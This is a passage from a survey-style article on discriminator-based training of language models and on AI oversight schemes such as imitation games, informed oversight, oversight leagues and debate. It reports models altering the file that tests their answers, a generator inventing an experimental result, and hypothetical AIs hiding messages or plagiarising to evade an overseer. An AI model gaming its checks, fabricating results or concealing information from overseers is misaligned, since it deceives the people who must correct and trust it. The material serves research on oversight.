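The product also discouraged cheating. In a task called Countdown-Code, the model has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, but it can also alter the file that tests its answer. Models trained on the test result alone learned to alter the file, and even with a KL penalty they cheated more than 96% of the time. VARL reduced this to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Cheating spread briefly after about 30 steps, then died out, presumably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. The method works here because about 90% of the demonstrations were honest; a discriminator trained on mostly dishonest examples would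 have rewarded cheating.

Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to a program that accompanies a live melody with chords. Rewarding chords that fit the melody had led earlier versions to repeat a few safe ones. One musician complained that such a system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Wu and colleagues added the reward $-\log(1-D)$ from a discriminator that compares the program's chord sequences with those of real songs. In simulations, the effective number of distinct chord patterns rose from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real music, and the chords fitted the melody slightly better.

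Twelve experienced musicians found that the new system adapted faster than an earlier one and gave them more control. The earlier system had also trained on less data, so only the simulations isolate the discriminator's effect. The discriminator did not prevent every kind of reward hacking. When Wu and colleagues removed some simple rules from the reward, the policy learned to produce invalid chord sequences.

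### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, tested whether a judge could replace the exact check altogether. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning or RAL, needs only questions with reference answers. The generator and the judge are separate language models, so the judge can be much larger. One round works like this:

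1. The generator writes several answers to each question, each after a stretch of reasoning.
2. Answers in the wrong format earn nothing, and the judge never sees them.
3. The judge reads the question and one final answer, without the reasoning, and replies with a single letter, A for "reference" or B for "generated". The probability it gives to A is the reward.
4. GRPO updates the generator, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point.
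5. The judge trains on the new answers and the matching reference answers, as an ordinary classifier.

The reward is the same probability that VARL uses, without the check. Because the generator's update holds the judge fixed, with an optimal judge it follows the gradient of $\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the even mixture of reference and generated answers. This is not exactly the gradient of the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, but both divergences are zero when the reference and generated distributions match exactly.

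Several parts of RAL correspond to known GAN failures:

| Part of RAL | How it works | GAN failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as reward | Keeps every reward between 0 and 1 | Exploding, erratic gradients |
| Update gate | Skips the judge's training while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75% | A discriminator too good to learn from |
| Replay buffer | Mixes old generated answers into the judge's training | Returning to old tricks that the discriminator has forgotten |
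| Averaged judge | Takes rewards from a moving average of the judge's parameters | Sudden changes in what the generator is rewarded for |

The gate never stays closed for more than 50 steps in a row (20 in the multiplication task), so the judge can't fall too far behind. Wu and colleagues used a similar gate, which opened only when the discriminator rated the program's chords as fairly realistic. Their discriminator needed only 67 updates during 1,000 policy updates.

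Bou and colleagues used the replay buffer and the averaged judge only in their last and hardest experiment, on grant abstracts. Only a third of the generated answers in each of the judge's batches were old, so the judge still trained mostly on the current generator's answers. This may be why the buffer didn't cause the trouble that Pfau and Vinyals had with theirs.

The averaged judge moves 0.5% of the way towards the newly trained one at each update, so it reflects roughly the last 200 updates. This smooths the reward but also delays it, and delay makes circling worse. Suppose the generator in the Dirac-GAN follows a running average of the discriminator's slope, which closes the gap to the current slope at a rate $a$. Near the equilibrium, the eigenvalues satisfy

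$$\lambda^3 + a\lambda^2 + \tfrac{a}{4} = 0.$$

For every positive $a$, two of the three solutions have positive real parts, so the orbit grows instead of staying the same size. In RAL, any damping has to come from another part of the training, such as the KL penalty.

### Tasks with a hidden check

Bou and colleagues first chose three tasks with exact answers and used the check only to measure progress. The generator had to multiply two four-digit numbers, solve Countdown-Code problems, or work out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation that writes its structure as a line of text. The table gives the share of correct answers, or for Countdown-Code the average reward, which includes a little partial credit:

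| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifiable reward times judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the size of the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge tried | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

RAL's lead over the verifiable reward in the first two columns is within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer, so it is safer to call those results a tie. RAL's lead on SMILES is clear. When every answer in a group is wrong, an exact check gives them all the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal. The judge can still score a near miss above a wild guess, and in the first two tasks its scores tended to be higher for answers closer to the correct one.

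Supervised fine-tuning beat every other method on SMILES, with a score of 0.945. It trains the model to give the answer directly, which apparently works for counting atoms, though it rarely works for multiplying two four-digit numbers. So RAL is not always the best way to use reference answers, even when it beats a verifiable reward.

The prompts in the first two tasks gave the judge some help. The multiplication prompt described the reference as the exact product, and the Countdown-Code prompt listed what makes a solution valid. The judge did not have to discover these criteria from examples, but it still had to learn to apply them in a single step, without writing out any reasoning. The multiplication judge may also have memorised some answers, since its 3,000 training steps went through the 20,000 questions about 19 times. If it had memorised the product for a question, it would be close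 to an exact check on that question. The SMILES prompt gave no such criteria, though the judge could have memorised answers there too.

### A frozen judge and a moving one

To test open-ended writing, Bou and colleagues collected 5,000 abstracts of biomedical papers and prompted the generator to write "a scientifically plausible research paper abstract", without mentioning biomedicine. In one run the judge was a frozen language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was shown a real abstract next to a generated one and told that the real ones were biomedical. The generator's reward rose steadily, but by the end, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in ecology rather than medicine.

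With RAL and a judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its starting level. Each judge received only one generated abstract at a time, so neither could detect repetition directly. But a judge that keeps training soon learns that an abstract on a topic the generator overuses, such as microplastics and oysters, is almost certainly fake.

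The two runs differed in more than whether the judge was frozen. Haiku compared pairs and gave a reward of 0 or 1, while RAL's judge scored single abstracts on a continuous scale and had trained on the real ones. The experiment by Ye and colleagues is closer to a fair test, because their frozen discriminator had trained on the same kind of data as the one that kept training, and the frozen one still failed. Together with the over-optimization of fixed reward models, this is good evidence that continuing to train the judge prevents some of the exploitation.

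In the last experiment, the generator wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. It had 32 billion parameters and its judge 235 billion. Evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract with the same title and had to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they picked the real one by mistake, where 50% would be pure guessing:

| Writer of the abstract | People fooled | Language models fooled |
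|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same generator before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human evaluators, who all had or were working towards a doctorate in a biomedical field, could not tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. But the untrained generator had already fooled them 44% of the time, and RAL's figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so their judgments are weak evidence that the training helped. The five language model evaluators are stronger evidence because their error rate rose from 4% or less to 35%. The models still did much better than chance, so RAL had not matched the real abstracts.

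Training never settled down, and in both writing tasks the generator's reward followed a sawtooth pattern. It climbed when the generator found something that fooled the judge, then dropped when the judge learned to spot it. In the grant experiment, the judge's accuracy on current abstracts kept falling and recovering, while its accuracy on old ones from the replay buffer stayed high. The generator apparently had to keep finding new ways to fool the judge, unlike a player in matching pennies, who can return to an old habit once the opponent stops guarding against it.

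RAL's abstracts fooled the outside evaluators more often as the run went on, but the rate sometimes fell sharply before recovering. The quality of the final model therefore depends partly on when training stops, as it did for BigGAN.

### How large should the judge be?

On Countdown-Code, where the generator had 1.7 billion parameters, RAL's smaller judges stopped helping or made the generator worse as training went on. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the generator did almost as well as one trained on the verifiable reward, and with a 32-billion-parameter judge it overtook that one after 4,000 steps. The judge isn't needed after training, but training with a judge nearly nineteen times the generator's size takes a lot of compute.

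Other researchers found no such benefit. When Ye and colleagues enlarged the discriminator for their smallest student from 3 to 7 billion parameters, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to continue transcripts of real meetings. They deliberately made the discriminator less than half the size of the generator so that it would not get too far ahead of the generator. Human evaluators preferred the generator's continuations to those of a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning, but liked the real continuations best.

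The update gate may explain part of the difference. A larger judge is more capable but also wins more easily. RAL can pause the judge's training when that happens, whereas GAD updates its discriminator in every round. The tasks may also matter, because even a small judge can learn to recognise GPT-5's style but may lack the ability to recognise a wrong product. Nobody has yet varied the judge's size with and without a gate on the same task, so these explanations remain guesses.

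### Resembling good answers and being good

A multiplication problem has only one correct answer, so an answer that matches the reference is right. With most writing, an answer can resemble the reference without being good. The judge learns whatever separates the model's answers from the reference answers, and quality may be a small part of that. When Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator on the full text of short stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. They had to give the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

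Bou and colleagues argue that such superficial cues stop helping the judge once the generator matches the references in length and format, so the judge has to look for deeper differences. Their grant abstracts fit this account to some extent, since later ones contained hypotheses based on earlier findings and experiments designed to test them. But the generator can keep improving this way only while the judge can still find differences, and R-AIRL's 31% without the answer check suggests that progress can stall early.

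Even a perfect judge would limit how good the generator can become. An answer better than any of the references is also unlike them, so the judge learns to classify it as generated. RARO's critic has the same incentive, since it gets full reward for identifying the expert's answer whether or not that answer is better. VARL partly avoids this problem because its discriminator judges only correct answers, so the policy can be right more often than the people it imitates without losing reward.

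The grant abstracts also contain claims that no judge could check. One of RAL's abstracts, for a proposal on acute kidney injury, reports that a new nanomedicine had worked better in mice than the most advanced drug in development. The abstract fooled all five language models and most of the human experts, but the generator was given only the title, and the experiment never took place. Real abstracts usually mention promising early results, so a judge that sees only the text will reward an invented result as readily as a real one. Bou and colleagues propose giving both models actual research results, so that the judge can compare an abstract with the evidence behind it.

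## Proposals to oversee AI with a trained distinguisher

RAL's judge accepted the invented kidney experiment because nothing in the text showed that it was invented. Safety researchers described this kind of problem about ten years earlier, when they first asked whether a discriminator (they often say "distinguisher") could help people supervise AI systems. In Arbital's *Reward engineering*, Paul Christiano grouped GANs with predictability minimization, as methods that replace a hard-to-optimise objective with one that a network learns. He expected such methods to matter for safety because it is impractical to ask a person to judge every action. Most of the proposals are short essays without experiments, but later work on GANs is relevant to several of their claims.

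### Why plain imitation can go wrong

An AI that only does what its user would do won't carry out a scheme that the user would never consider, which makes it seem safe. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, however, Christiano gives an example in which imitation defeats its own purpose. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the rest. The robot can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

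The robot then imitates most convincingly by failing every time. The person wants it to stack the blocks slowly, but no demonstration shows this, so if the robot always stacks slowly, an optimal discriminator never makes a mistake and the GAN's value function is 0. If the robot always fails, the value function is about −0.20, the lowest the robot can make it.

Christiano's fallback was to have the AI maximise a score, such as a person's rating of each action. That suits a system too weak to fool the rater, while imitation suits one powerful enough to copy people well. But a real system may have uneven abilities, so it might be able to manipulate its user without being able to imitate a person.

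### Meeting halfway

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* contains Christiano's attempt to combine the two approaches. The person does the task in a way that the AI is able to copy. The game has three players:

- Hugh, the human overseer, always completes the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
- Arthur, the AI, tries to make its work look like Hugh's.
- Eva, another AI, examines the work and guesses who did it.

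Arthur corresponds to a GAN's generator, Eva to its discriminator and Hugh to the real data. Unlike the real data in a GAN, which stay fixed, Hugh adapts to Arthur. In the block example, Eva would recognise Hugh by his speed, so Hugh would slow down. Once Hugh always takes 10 seconds, Arthur can match him exactly and no longer benefits from failing, because Hugh never fails.

Christiano's companion essay on Arbital gives another example. In a video game, the human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do. Eva may learn that whoever collects a star is human. If the AI trains against this rule, it may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could otherwise score as highly as the person. Under Christiano's scheme, the player finds out what Eva has learned and stops collecting stars. Eva then has to look for another difference, and the process repeats.

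Eva's judgments therefore train Arthur and also show Hugh how she tells him apart from Arthur. Hugh can use her judgments only if he understands them, so Christiano suggests giving him detailed feedback, making Eva's model transparent or training Eva to explain her guesses. With a linear classifier like the one in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, Hugh could read the weights. In harder cases, he might need AI assistants. For example, he could control a character by telling an AI where to move it, so that the character's path looks less human.

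Neither Arthur nor Eva is rewarded for outcomes in the world. Arthur earns reward only when Eva guesses wrong, so it gains nothing from money, influence or even a well-built tower unless these make its work look like Hugh's. Any planning towards a goal in the world comes from Hugh. Christiano thought that this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it will attribute the action to Arthur. Developers could also block any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's.

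This safety argument depends on how accurate Eva's guesses are. Arthur still optimises against them, and such optimisation can produce bad outputs that score well. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, attacked reward models and obtained high scores for gibberish.

### What Arthur can learn

Christiano describes the tasks that Arthur can learn as those within the "intersection" of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but the intersection of their abilities includes no way of moving.

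Eva divides all the ways of doing a task into those it attributes to Hugh and those it attributes to Arthur. The intersection can't do the task if Eva can learn a division in which neither can succeed by any method attributed to the other. Walking and crawling form such a division, but fast and slow stacking don't, because Hugh can also stack slowly.

The intersection may be much weaker than either player alone. To overcome this weakness, Hugh would work with AI assistants from earlier rounds, so that he could demonstrate more than an unaided person could. Christiano was unsure how often this would work.

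Playing the full game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time, so Christiano also describes a cheaper version for everyday use:

1. Arthur chooses an action. Usually the action takes effect at once.
2. Occasionally, at random or when another AI suspects an error, the system pauses before the action takes effect. Hugh and Eva study the situation without seeing Arthur's choice.
3. Hugh asks Eva how it sees the situation. He then picks an action that he would want Arthur to take and that Eva is likely to attribute to Arthur.
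4. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which. If the guess is right, Eva earns 1 and Arthur loses 1. If it is wrong, the payoffs are reversed.

Arthur chooses every action as if it will be checked. But most actions take effect unchecked, so the scheme depends on Arthur having learned well enough beforehand.

### Answering only the last move

Christiano warns that Eva shouldn't train only on Arthur's current strategy. Like the networks that circle an equilibrium, the two could then cycle indefinitely, with Eva losing every time. Christiano recommends a general version of Abbeel and Ng's approach, in which Eva trains against all past strategies with equal weight, with an added reward for unpredictable play.

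Experience with GANs supports the warning more clearly than the remedy. Methods of this kind guarantee good results for the average of all rounds, but developers of neural networks usually want to keep the latest network. Using old samples in training also stopped Pfau and Vinyals's generator from learning, though RAL's judge trained on some without this problem.

Christiano also argued that either side could move first without essentially changing the game. If Eva moved first, she could settle on a model before Hugh planned his demonstration, and he would have only that model to study. In an idealised GAN, though, the order matters, because a discriminator that must commit first can do no better than give every input a score of one half. Eva would therefore have to keep learning after Hugh's demonstration.

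### Teachers that adapt to their students

The most closely related experiments come from robotics, where engineers often train one network to teach another. The teacher learns in a simulator with information a real robot won't have, such as the position of every obstacle. The student then learns to copy the teacher using only camera images. If two situations look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the student can't copy the teacher in both, however long it trains. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) calls the resulting loss of performance an irreducible imitation gap.

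Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, reduced this gap by changing the teacher. They subtracted from its reward $r$ the KL divergence between its action probabilities and the student's:

$$r(s,a) - \text{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The teacher therefore loses reward in situations where the student would act differently. In one test, both had to reach the far side of a maze in which only the teacher could tell lava from safe ground. Without the penalty, the teacher took a shortcut through the maze that the student couldn't follow. With the penalty, the teacher walked around the maze, and the student copied it easily. In another test, a teacher flying a drone didn't need the camera, but learned to point it forwards so that the student could see obstacles.

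Mammadov and colleagues object that this penalty changes the task's original reward, and that the right balance between the penalty and the reward is sensitive to the environment. RAIL instead restricts what the teacher can use. Two networks convert the teacher's and the student's observations into a shared format, and they learn to give matching outputs for the same situation and different outputs for different ones. The teacher's policy sees only this shared format, so the student can later run the same policy. Reinforcement learning must not adjust the two networks, because that would reintroduce the teacher's private information. RAIL left a smaller gap than strong alternatives in several simulated environments. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) combines a shared format with adversarial imitation learning, which brings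 the method closer to Christiano's game, and also reports a much smaller gap.

These results show that a demonstrator can learn to behave in ways that a more limited imitator can copy. But each demonstrator was a network that could practise at length in a simulator, while Hugh is a person with limited time. The robotic students also lacked information, whereas Arthur may lack skill, and missing skills would be harder for Hugh to identify than missing information.

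### A distinguisher that knows only grammar

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses using GANs to imitate people without asking them to adapt. Writing down everything people value looks impossibly hard, and it may be easier to have an AI do what a trusted person would do after some time to think. If the AI did this correctly, the result should be no worse than if the person had the AI's abilities.

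In one proposal, a system is trained on a large collection of a person's answers to answer a series of questions the way that person would. A discriminator tries to tell the system's answers from the person's. This fails if the discriminator isn't capable enough. A discriminator that can judge grammar but not content can only train the system to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. Damani and colleagues ran into a similar problem when their discriminator judged short stories largely by length.

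Taylor and colleagues also doubted that imitation would extend to difficult work. To imitate an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, an AI might need a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives an example that favours the adversarial method. Suppose the people in the training data always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't. A discriminator can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve one, so it can easily identify the imitator's attempts, and the score reflects the failure. The method also never requires more than imitation, so a system that can imitate a person efficiently gets a good score by doing so.

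The method works well where checking an answer is easier than producing one. RAL's results on multiplication fit this, since a generator trained with a sufficiently large judge did about as well as one trained with an exact check.

### Informed oversight

Other tasks are easier to do badly than to check. Taylor and colleagues describe a system trained to write novels, which could copy an existing novel and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. Anybody who saw the two books side by side would notice the copying at once, but an overseer who suspects it doesn't know which book was copied and may have to compare the result with every book. The system may therefore escape detection even if it is much less intelligent than the overseer.

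This is the problem of informed oversight, which Arbital's *Informed oversight* states more formally. Suppose an overseer gives an output $y$ the reward $B(y)$, and the output's true value is $U(y)$. Training on $B$ works as intended if $B(y)$ is still a good estimate of $U(y)$ given everything the AI knows. The overseer's greater intelligence doesn't guarantee this, because the AI knows how it produced $y$ and the overseer may not.

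Suppose an AI draws pictures of cats and hides a message in some of them that only a third party can read. If the overseer can't distinguish these pictures from the others, it has to reward both equally. In general, somebody who wants to alter an output needs only one way to do it, while an inspector has to consider every possible way.

A discriminator in a GAN has the same problem. If it can't detect the copied novel or the hidden message, training treats the generator as having matched the data.

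An overseer can't reward a difference it can't detect, so training wouldn't push an AI towards hidden messages unless something else encouraged them. Copying is more worrying because it is easier than writing a good novel, and a system under pressure to score well is likely to find the easier method. The invented results in RAL's grant abstracts are a real example of a system finding an easier method.

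Training can leave behind mainly the errors that overseers miss, even if the AI system has no intent to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about AI systems that do safety research. Suppose a system makes 90 errors that reviewers would catch and 10 that they would miss. If training removes 99% of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the others, about 11 errors remain. Reviewers would miss 92% of these, up from 10% before training, and the system would look almost faultless to them.

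### Asking the AI for a report

One reply is to make the AI provide the missing information. Christiano suggested that it produce a report with each action to help the overseer judge that action. The novelist's report might list every work the story draws on. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows what form such reports should take in general. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message or a kind of misconduct the designers never thought of.

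Rewarding the reports is also difficult. Suppose the AI's reward is the overseer's rating of its action plus a bonus for an informative report. Saunders explains in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this distorts the AI's behaviour when a good explanation would lower the rating.

For example, suppose an overseer gives an original story 7 points. A copied story gets 9 points if the overseer doesn't know it is copied, and 2 if the report admits it. The bonus goes to reports that change the overseer's mind, so the original story earns no bonus. The AI does best by copying and hiding it if the bonus is below 7, and by copying and admitting it if the bonus is above 7, so no size of bonus makes it write the original story.

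Some claims also have no short proof. An AI can show that part of a Sudoku solution is correct by revealing the rest. It can't easily prove that a picture contains no hidden message, although somebody who knew of a message could prove it was there. A commenter on Arbital's page therefore asks how to elicit the arguments against an output, which is the aim of debate between AI systems.

### Looking inside the AI

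The overseer could also examine how the AI arrived at its output. If a program looked up a painting and then copied it, a record of what it looked at would show this. But the program might have memorised the painting in its parameters during training, and then the overseer would have to understand those parameters.

Christiano pointed out in a comment on *a possible training procedure for human imitators* that access of this kind creates a further problem in an adversarial imitation game. A discriminator that can see the generator's internal state can tell immediately that a person didn't produce the output, so it doesn't need to examine the output itself, and the generator can never win. Transparency can therefore help an overseer who rates actions, but not a discriminator that has to tell whether a person produced them.

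### Training on likelihood instead

Developers could drop the discriminator and return to maximum likelihood. The imitator predicts a person's answer piece by piece, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. It produces its own answers by sampling from its predictions.

This largely removes the problem of hidden messages, because nobody has to detect them. If the people in the data draw ordinary cats, an imitator that puts half of its probability on altered pictures has only half left for ordinary ones, which raises its loss by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, per picture. An imitator that made only altered pictures would give the real ones zero probability, so its loss would be infinite. Rare alterations would be hard to notice in practice, however, because altering one picture in a thousand raises the loss by only about 0.001 per picture.

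The main drawback is the extra computation, because predicting an answer can be harder than producing a similar one. For example, if a person multiplies two large random primes and writes down the product, an imitator can easily do the same. But to show that it gave a particular product a high probability, the imitator would have to find the two primes, and factoring large numbers is hard. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues note that variational autoencoders can imitate people efficiently only with methods that can also run in reverse, from the output back to the choices behind it.

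*A possible training procedure for human imitators* describes a partial remedy. The imitator first generates intermediate data, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, and then the answer. During training, it receives the person's answer, proposes intermediate data that could have led to it, and uses that data to estimate the answer's probability. Estimating the probability this way is often easier than predicting the answer directly, but it may still be harder than fooling a discriminator.

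RAL's multiplication task shows how large the difference can be. Supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on the reference answers, almost never found the right product, while the adversarial method usually did. The adversarial method's generator could reason before it answered. This reasoning served as the intermediate data, which the method didn't have to infer from the answers.

Likelihood scores are also hard to interpret. When an imitator can't solve Sudoku puzzles, a discriminator catches it every time, but a low log-probability might only mean that people's answers vary a lot. Arbital lists this as a disadvantage alongside the amount of computation required. Likelihood training still has an advantage, because it discourages failures that nobody can see, while a discriminator exposes the ones that are easy to check.

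### Oversight leagues

A 2022 proposal for "oversight leagues" keeps the adversarial game but aims to keep the evaluator always ahead of the AI. It assumes that a sufficiently capable AI can exploit any fixed evaluator, and that people can't improve fast enough to be the evaluators. The idea came partly from AlphaStar, a program that learned the computer game StarCraft II by playing against a league of its own past and present versions.

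In an oversight league, the AI and the evaluator also train against each other's current and past versions. The evaluator gets some additional training that the AI doesn't:

- It trains against simulated future versions of the AI. This resembles unrolled GANs, except that there the generator looks ahead.
- It trains on inputs with tiny changes, chosen to cause the largest possible errors.
- A program alters inputs heavily until the evaluator gives them the highest score it can. The evaluator then learns to treat the results as bad examples.

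The last item addresses Soares's worry about the image that a network scores as most face-like. But it assumes that the inputs the evaluator scores highest are always bad. As the evaluator improves, some of these inputs might be good, and the evaluator would then learn to reject them.

The proposal also assumes that even a small lead for the AI would be catastrophic, because the AI could use it to gain a lasting advantage. Experience with GANs gives little hope of avoiding small leads. RAL's generator repeatedly got ahead of its judge, and in a league the first such lead could be enough for a catastrophe.

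Critics raised the more basic objection that many different evaluators fit the same examples of good behaviour, and nothing ensures that training picks the right one. Taylor and colleagues report an example from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to identify insects on microscope slides. The classifier was very accurate, but it relied on the size of the air bubbles in the slides, which differed between insects because the laboratory had prepared their slides on different days. Bubble size therefore fitted the training data as well as the insects themselves did.

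The proposal's defence is that the AI keeps supplying new and trickier bad examples, each of which rules out some of the wrong evaluators. GANs offer some support for this, since they get close to distributions that nobody can define, though their images still have faults. But the insect classifier would need a correctly labelled slide that shows the right insect with the wrong bubbles, and the AI in a league has no particular reason to produce one. If the evaluator treats everything the AI does as bad, it will also penalise good behaviour, just as a GAN's discriminator learns to label a perfect copy fake. A league may therefore make an evaluator better at applying its standard without correcting that standard if it is wrong.

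### What an overseer may lack

One advantage of GANs is that their labels are always correct, because the program knows which images it generated. Eva's labels are also correct, but they record who acted, not whether the action was good. Schemes that rely on human ratings need people to judge quality, and Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, expect those judgments to become less reliable as AI systems become more capable. They propose modelling what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour so that developers can interpret the ratings better. This could help when an evaluator's mistakes are predictable, but somebody still has to know what the evaluator failed to see.

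The other conditions may fail too:

| Condition | In a GAN | When overseeing an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine samples | Developers have thousands or millions of real images | People can demonstrate only what they can do, alone or with AI assistants |
| Correct labels | The program knows where each image came from | Labels of origin are correct but don't measure quality, and ratings of quality can be wrong |
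| Comparable ability | Developers choose the size of both networks and can pause one that gets too far ahead | The AI may outgrow its overseer, or know things about its own output that the overseer can't find out |
| Harmless errors during training | Developers delete a bad image | An action may take effect before anybody checks it, and some actions are irreversible |
| A use for the discriminator after equilibrium | Developers need only the generator, so they can discard a discriminator that scores everything one half | The overseer still has to catch bad actions after training, but a discriminator at equilibrium no longer separates good actions from bad ones |

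## Debate and prover–verifier games

An overseer who can't tell whether an AI's work is good may still be able to follow an argument about it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a judge, who only has to decide which argued better. In prover–verifier games, which were proposed later, one model writes solutions and a weaker one learns to check them. Like a GAN, both schemes use a contest, but the judge has to tell true from false instead of real from generated.

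### The rules of debate

A debate has five steps:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and both train to win more often.

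After training, users need only the answer from step 2.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point but can assess each one once raised. The debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out everything else about Alaska and Bali. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

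The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and at a Nash equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question and worry, for instance, that people may believe whichever debater agrees with them.

"AI Safety via Debate" mentions GANs in only one passage, which notes that the best image generators of the time used competitive training and that debate could borrow from research on it. The paper doesn't compare the judge with a discriminator, but it does describe how debate training might cycle, much as GAN training does. Both debaters could become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

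### What a weak judge could decide

To estimate how much debate could add to a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and longer debates reach larger classes:

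| What the judge receives | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | $H(q)$ | P |
| One argument, $x$ | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| An argument and a reply, $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

The symbols $\exists x\, \forall y$ mean that Alice can find an argument that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

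Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below $2^{100}$, a range of about $10^{30}$ numbers. Alice states the total and how many are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from that check, the judge only has to add and subtract.

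The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It shows only that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the debate about primes, Bob must know which half of Alice's claim contains the error, but a real debater may know only that she is wrong somewhere. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly test the number and learn that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then splits her claim into two statements: the number has no factor below some value $m$, and it has none between $m$ and the number's square root. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime.

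Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a computer program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

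Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid this cost by giving the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

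Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, if the factor is equally likely to lie in either range, he can give both statements a probability of one half. Alice can't find the factor either, so she can't reliably say which probability is too low. If neither debater can find an error, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using a comparable amount of computation.

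However, an honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct is unstable. If Bob gives each step a 99% probability of being correct, his numbers are consistent with one step always being wrong. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are sound, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The main theorem in the paper's first version had an error, which a July 2026 version corrects by redefining stability. The theorem describes ideal play, so it doesn't show that training would find these strategies.

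### Judges in experiments

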